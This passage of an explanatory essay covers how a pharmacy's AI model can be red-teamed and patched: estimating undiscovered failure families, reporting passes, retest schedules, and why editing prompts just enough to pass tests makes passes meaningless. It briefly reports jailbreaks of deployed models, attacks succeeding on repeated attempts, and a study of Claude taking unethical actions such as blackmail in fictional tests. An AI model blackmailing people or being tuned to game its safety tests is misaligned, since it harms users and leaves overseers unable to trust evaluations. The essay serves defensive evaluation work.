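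In all three runs, the attacks' loss of variety was clear only late in training. In two of them, variety first rose well above its starting level. A team that checked variety after the first few rounds could easily have concluded that there was no problem.

Training doesn't always involve such a sharp trade-off. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from the best of the trained attackers were only slightly less varied on average than those from an untrained model. The more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both success and variety, but it made training less stable and ruined some attackers.

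Both studies show that an attacker's success rate can rise while the range of attacks it tries narrows. Because they trained the attackers' weights, they don't show how quickly human testers run out of ideas.

### Estimating what the search has missed

The pharmacy needs some way to judge whether its testers have stopped finding new problems because few remain. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the failures that are the only ones of their family. Suppose the 60 dangerous replies fall into families, and 12 of the replies have no relatives among the other 59. The estimate is

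12 / 60 = 20%,

so about one in five further failures should belong to a family that the testers haven't seen.

To see why this works, imagine that any of the 60 failures could have come last. For 12 of them, the family would then have been new to the testers. If the next failure comes from the same kind of search, it has about the same chance, 12 in 60, of belonging to a new family.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only 60 failures. If another six families appeared exactly twice, the standard error would be about 8 points by a standard approximation, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 35%.

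The 20% is a share of failures, not of conversations. If the testers held 1,500 conversations to find their 60 failures, the expected rate of new families is 12/1,500, or one for every 125 further conversations. The rate per conversation is more useful for deciding whether another week of testing is worth the money.

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet recorded. In *STADS*, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme (2018) adapted it for *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find faults. He counted the different paths that inputs took through the software's code instead of species.

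In one example, a fuzzer tested a program that reads image files:

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Inputs expected per new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1.3 million |

The fuzzer had found no crashes by either time, so counting only crashes would have given a tester no sign of progress. The time since the last new path wasn't much help either, because it could change by a factor of thousands within seconds. The Good–Turing estimate was much steadier and showed that new paths had become about ten times rarer.

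A related formula estimates the number of families still to find. It squares the number of families seen once, then divides by double the number seen twice. With 12 families seen once and six seen twice, the pharmacy would have about 144/12 = 12 left to find. This estimate can be too low. After one day, Böhme's formula implied that about 110 paths remained, but the fuzzer found roughly 300 more over the next six days.

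Red-teaming needs some precautions that path counting doesn't. The pharmacy has to define its families before counting, because grouping every fictional pretext into one family leaves fewer families that appear only once. It should also leave the prompt unchanged during the count. If developers patch each family as soon as it appears, no tester can find it twice, and the estimate rises toward 100% however few families are left.

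### When testers build on their successes

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that testers keep searching in the same way, but good testers change how they search. Suppose they go back to the 12 failures without relatives and write two successful variants of each. They now have 84 failures, and because every family has appeared at least twice, the estimate falls from 20% to 0%, even though the testers haven't searched anywhere new. An automated attacker whose search narrows as it improves, like Tava's, could also produce a misleadingly low estimate.

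Fuzzers have a related problem. Many of them keep inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from those, so a fault that was once very hard to reach becomes easier to find. Böhme's first study found that the usual estimates of the remaining risk still performed reasonably well for one such fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that this problem, which it calls *adaptive bias*, makes the standard estimates substantially too low. An engineer who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the bias.

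The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that one input can uncover many new pieces of code, because some code is reachable only through other code. Counting each piece separately therefore overstates how often new discoveries will occur. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one piece seen only once. In their tests, someone using the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before deciding to stop.

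The same thing can happen in a long conversation with the pharmacy's assistant, which may give dangerous replies in several new families once a tester gets past the first refusal. If eight of the 12 lone failures came from two conversations and the other four came from four separate ones, Lee and Böhme's method would count six conversations instead of 12 failures. The expected rate would fall from one new family per 125 conversations to one conversation with at least one new family per 250.

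None of these estimates covers what the testers would never think to try. Böhme likewise notes that estimates for a fuzzer apply only to inputs it can generate. If the pharmacy's four testers all write in English, a low estimate shouldn't reassure the pharmacy about conversations in Spanish.

A second team is a more direct check. Suppose new testers attack the same unpatched prompt and get 40 dangerous replies. If they searched the same way as the first team, about eight should belong to new families. If 22 do, the first team had begun to run out of ideas while the assistant still had faults left to find. The pharmacy could also pause its automated attacker's training and start another from scratch, though two copies of the same model may miss many of the same faults.

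### Reporting a pass

The pharmacy should report its regression result and its latest search separately. The regression result might be that the assistant now handles all 60 known failures. The search report should include the prompt and model tested, the testers' experience, the time they spent, and how many new families they found. The pharmacy could write, "Four testers new to the product spent 80 hours on prompt version 16. They got nine dangerous replies in three new families, the first after five hours." If the testers find nothing, the pharmacy can report that they found no dangerous replies in 80 hours, without calling the assistant safe.

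The number of times testers try each attack also matters. In CAISI's hijacking study, the average success rate of attacks on five kinds of task rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Customers can repeat a request, so a model that refuses the first attempt might still comply on the tenth.

Percentages from a developer's own set of attacks need the same care. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't mean that a new attack would have an 8.5% chance of working.

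The version number matters because developers usually patch the product after the search. The Decoder, a news site, reports that UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. The published finding therefore described an earlier version. The pharmacy's findings would also describe an earlier version if it patched the nine new failures and launched without another search.

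### When to search again

A team can renew its red-teaming after a model change, after a set number of patches, or on fixed dates. Each choice leaves different gaps:

| Trigger | Good for finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Old patches that don't suit it | Later bad patches, new public attacks |
| Ten patches, say | Side effects of editing | Model changes, one very harmful patch |
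| Every quarter | New public attacks, unannounced model changes | Faults that appear between searches |

Developers should run a new red-teaming search when the model changes, even if the prompt hasn't, because patches that suit one model can make another less safe, as they seemed to in the Intel study.

Some edits are riskier than others, and a count of patches doesn't reflect this. Fixing a typo is unlikely to matter, but a developer who adds a broad permission or removes a prohibition should ask for a new search immediately rather than wait for the tenth patch.

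Red-teaming on fixed dates is useful because attackers keep learning even when the product stays the same. The 10-minute break in UK AISI's comparison used a weakness that was already public. Large developers may search continuously, as OpenAI planned to do with automated red-teaming while GPT-5.6 was in use. A pharmacy could retest its known failures after every patch and save the more expensive human searches for larger changes and fixed dates.

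The right interval also depends on how likely each search is to find a fault. Suppose a fault appears on a random day, and each quarterly search has a 50% chance of finding it. On average, the first search comes 45 days later and finding the fault takes one further quarter, for a total of about 135 days. A monthly search with a 20% chance of finding the fault takes the same time on average, with 15 days until the first search and four further months.

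This calculation assumes that each search has the same chance of finding the fault, whatever happened before. If the same testers return every month with the same ideas, they will probably miss a fault in February if they missed it in January. The pharmacy might then do better with four searches a year, each by different people, than with twelve by the same team.

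## When is it right to edit against known failures?

If a product is known to give a dangerous answer, its developers should fix it straight away, even if the fix is narrow and spoils the test that exposed the problem. The dispute is over how much a later pass shows. A pass can be good evidence of safety if the team discards failed prompts and writes new ones, but it may mean almost nothing if the team alters a failed prompt just enough to pass.

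### Fixing the danger first

Suppose a red-teamer finds that the pharmacy's assistant tells a customer taking warfarin, a blood thinner, that ibuprofen is safe. Together the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. The developers could block that answer within an hour, and the risk of overfitting doesn't justify leaving the answer in place while they look for a better fix.

In January 2026 Google removed its AI summaries from searches such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", after the Guardian reported that they could lead people to wrongly assume their results were healthy. Storyboard18 reports that rewordings such as "lft reference range" could still bring up a summary, though none of the variants checked several hours later did. According to Android Authority, the British Liver Trust said the reworded searches returned the same incorrect information. The first fix helped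 people who typed the reported phrases, but retesting only those phrases would have shown complete success while the problem remained.

Sometimes a prompt edit is the only fix available in time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. OpenAI traced this to a training reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so it added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The instruction suppressed the symptom in that one product, and OpenAI separately removed the reward from training.

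Once developers fix a failure, they should keep its test to catch regressions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting a suite with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and says a regression suite should pass nearly 100% of the time.

### Choosing with a test or editing to pass it

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that using a test to choose among AI models is very different from training them to pass it. His test was meant to detect misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. The same arithmetic applies to prompts if we call a prompt "good" when it keeps the pharmacy's customers safe.

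Suppose 10% of the prompts the developers might write are good, and the test suite gives the right verdict on 90% of good prompts and 90% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 prompts, 100 are good and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 bad prompts, another 90 pass by mistake. So

P(good | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If the developers throw away every prompt that fails and write a new one, the prompt they ship has a 50% chance of being good. They will need five or six attempts on average.

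Now suppose the developers alter each failed prompt just enough to pass, without making it any safer. All 1,000 prompts pass, including the 810 bad ones that failed at first. Only 100 of the 1,000 are good, so a prompt that passes has a 10% chance of being good, the same as before anyone ran the test.

The second result depends on the assumption that a small change can make a failing bad candidate pass while leaving it bad. MacDermott made this assumption about a model's weights, but it is at least as plausible for prompts, where adding one sentence can be enough.

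### Where prompt editing falls

Most real editing falls between selection and optimisation. Discarding a failed prompt and writing a new one from the pharmacy's policy, without using the failed tests, is closer to selection, while adding a sentence aimed at a failed test is closer to optimisation.

In *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), six of the developers interviewed described trying random changes until a defect went away. This is partly selection, because the changes aren't designed around the test. But each new prompt is nearly identical to the last, so the developer isn't testing an independent candidate each time. If the original prompt was bad, most of its close variants will be too, and the developer may just find one that happens to pass.

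A developer who reads a failure and works out its cause is optimising, but may also make the prompt safer. MacDermott's 10% leaves this out. Let *q* be the share of the 810 failing bad prompts that editing turns into good ones. If all the prompts pass after editing, the share that are good is

0.10 + 0.81 × *q*.

About 18% of the passing prompts are good when *q* is 10%, and about half are when *q* is 50%. The second share is the same as with selection, but no prompts are discarded. Developers can't estimate *q* from the passes, because every prompt passes whatever *q* is. They need tests that didn't guide the edits.

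There is evidence that editing from a few failures can produce general improvements. In *Harness-R1* (2026), an editing model read ten of another model's failures on each of three benchmarks and wrote one patch per benchmark. The other model's weights stayed frozen. The patches raised success on 1,270 other tasks by an average of 8.9 points, with gains in all three repetitions. However, the editing model had been trained for this job, and the tasks involved shopping, household chores and databases rather than safety. One of the benchmarks was ALFWorld, which an editing model may already know from its training.

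### When selection works less well

Selection is much weaker if good candidates are rare and the test is poor. MacDermott accepted this objection. If only 1% of candidates are good, and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, passing raises the odds that a candidate is good from 1:99 to 2:99, which is about a 2% chance.

Commenters also pointed out that the attempts are probably not independent. The pharmacy's developers might write every prompt from the same policy, which might not mention blood thinners. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that the policy leads only to good prompts and a 90% chance that it leads only to bad ones. If the first prompt passes, it still has a 50% chance of being good. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance of being good. After two failures, a third prompt that passes has about a 1% chance. Each failure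 is evidence that something is wrong with the policy, so a team should report how many prompts it discarded before one passed.

Trying many prompts on the same questions also makes a lucky pass more likely and uses up the feedback budget of a held-out set.

A published response to MacDermott makes a broader objection: proxies for alignment don't divide cleanly into those used for training and those used for validation. An ordinary training objective already contains many signals that correlate with alignment. The response uses Bayes' rule in this form:

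odds(good | pass) = [P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)] × odds(good).

In MacDermott's example, selection gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, so a candidate that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Using the test to guide development might reduce the bracketed ratio from 9 to 1, so that a pass carries no information. But if the guidance also raised the odds that a candidate is good from 1:9 to 2:1, that chance would be 67%. Using a test to guide development is therefore worthwhile if it improves the candidates by more than it weakens the test.

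The pharmacy can't separate the two completely either. One person writes the prompt and another decides what counts as a pass, but both work from the same policy, so even a prompt written without seeing the tests has used some of the information in them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training, restates MacDermott's argument and treats this separation as a matter of degree ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). It argues that signals kept out of training are much more useful for evaluation, particularly if their mistakes differ from those of the signals used in training. By that reasoning, the pharmacy should use known failures to improve the prompt and hold back tests that are likely to catch different faults.

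### Two patches for one failure

The developers could fix the warfarin failure with either of these instructions:

- **Naming the drugs:** "Never tell a customer who takes warfarin that ibuprofen is safe."
- **Stating the rule:** "Before saying that a painkiller is suitable, find out what else the customer takes. If they take a blood thinner, warn them against anti-inflammatory painkillers and refer them to a pharmacist."

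Either would probably pass the original test. These new ones could tell them apart:

| New test | Naming the drugs | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin with a brand of ibuprofen | Probably passes | Should pass |
| Warfarin with naproxen, another anti-inflammatory | May fail | Should pass |
| Ibuprofen with apixaban, another blood thinner | May fail | Should pass |
| A customer who mentions warfarin only if asked | Probably fails | Should pass |
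| Warfarin with an occasional paracetamol, which the assistant should allow | Should pass | May refuse |
| Ibuprofen for a customer who has said they take nothing else | Should pass | May ask again |

These predictions could be wrong. The model may generalize from the first instruction and warn about naproxen as well, or it may have handled naproxen correctly before the patch. The developers should therefore run the unpatched prompt on the same tests.

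The last two rows check whether the rule goes too far. Anthropic had to check for this too when it tuned web search in its Claude app, using some questions that needed a search and others that the model could answer from what it knew. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests.

A broader rule isn't always better. The essay on monitors suggests describing a failure at several levels of generality, then extracting a principle to train on. For the pharmacy, the levels might run from these two drugs, to blood thinners with anti-inflammatory painkillers, to all harmful combinations. An instruction to "watch for harmful combinations" covers the most cases but may not change what the assistant does. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) instructs its automatic editor not to overfit to one entity or benchmark item and to keep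 the prompt "concrete enough to change behavior".

OpenAI's goblin instruction names both specific creatures and a general category. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes the instruction, which prohibits mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The pharmacy could similarly state the general rule and give warfarin with ibuprofen as an example.

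If a rule causes harm elsewhere, narrowing it may be the right repair. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) describes an automatic editor that receives a list of the questions its last revision fixed and broke, with instructions to keep the fixes and limit the harmful part to the situation it was meant for. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) likewise favours patches that state when they apply, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", over brittle text-matching rules.

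The best evidence for teaching principles comes from training a model's weights. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests. This only reduced the failure rate from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

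Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This dataset was much less like the tests, but it worked as well as a set of near-copies of the tests 28 times its size. It also did better on a separate, broader assessment of the model's behaviour. They consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. For a broad failure, they warn that it may fix only the symptom and make the remaining problem harder to detect.

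The evidence from prompts is weaker. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), scores tended to improve after automatic patches added general checks, such as verifying an answer or its units. Some specialised safeguards had weak or negative associations with the next score. The paper suggests that the optimiser added those safeguards for harder problems. It measured all these scores on the training questions.

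### What to claim after a patch

Passing the original test once may not even show that the patch fixed the failure on that test. If the old prompt gave the dangerous answer in 20% of runs, a useless patch would still pass a single rerun 80% of the time. Its chance of passing every rerun falls below 5% only after 14 reruns. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate on this one question is below about 1% takes 300 runs without a failure.

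They also need to rerun the old prompt. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, tested an edit to a support assistant for supercomputer users that asked too many clarifying questions. They ran 288 questions through two models with fixed weights:

| | Original prompt, first run | Original prompt, rerun | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: asked for clarification | 145 | 128 | 101 |
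| Claude Opus 4.8: should have asked but didn't | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6: asked for clarification | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6: should have asked but didn't | 15 | 17 | 24 |

For Claude, comparing the edited prompt with the first run gives a drop of 44, but 17 of those disappeared on a rerun with no edit, so 27 is a fairer estimate. The opposite error increased on both models, which a test for unnecessary questions alone would have missed. Answers on control questions also changed, so Jiang and colleagues say they would need a placebo edit to tell whether the instruction caused the effect or any change to the prompt would have.

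To show that a patch generalises, developers have to test it on questions other than the ones that prompted it. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) describes an automatic system that writes a patch only after five failures of the same type, then checks it on held-out examples. A pharmacy can't wait for five customers to get dangerous advice from its chatbot, but its staff can write related questions as soon as they see the first failure, and withhold some from whoever writes the patch so that they can be used to test it.

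After these checks, the pharmacy might report: "Version 17 gave no dangerous answer in 300 runs of the reported question. It passed 54 of 60 new questions about other blood thinners and painkillers, while version 16, tested on the same day, passed 41. It wrongly refused 3 of 40 harmless questions, compared with 2 for version 16." If the developers then patch the six failures, they can say they fixed six more known faults, but they will need new questions to show that the assistant has become safer on other questions.
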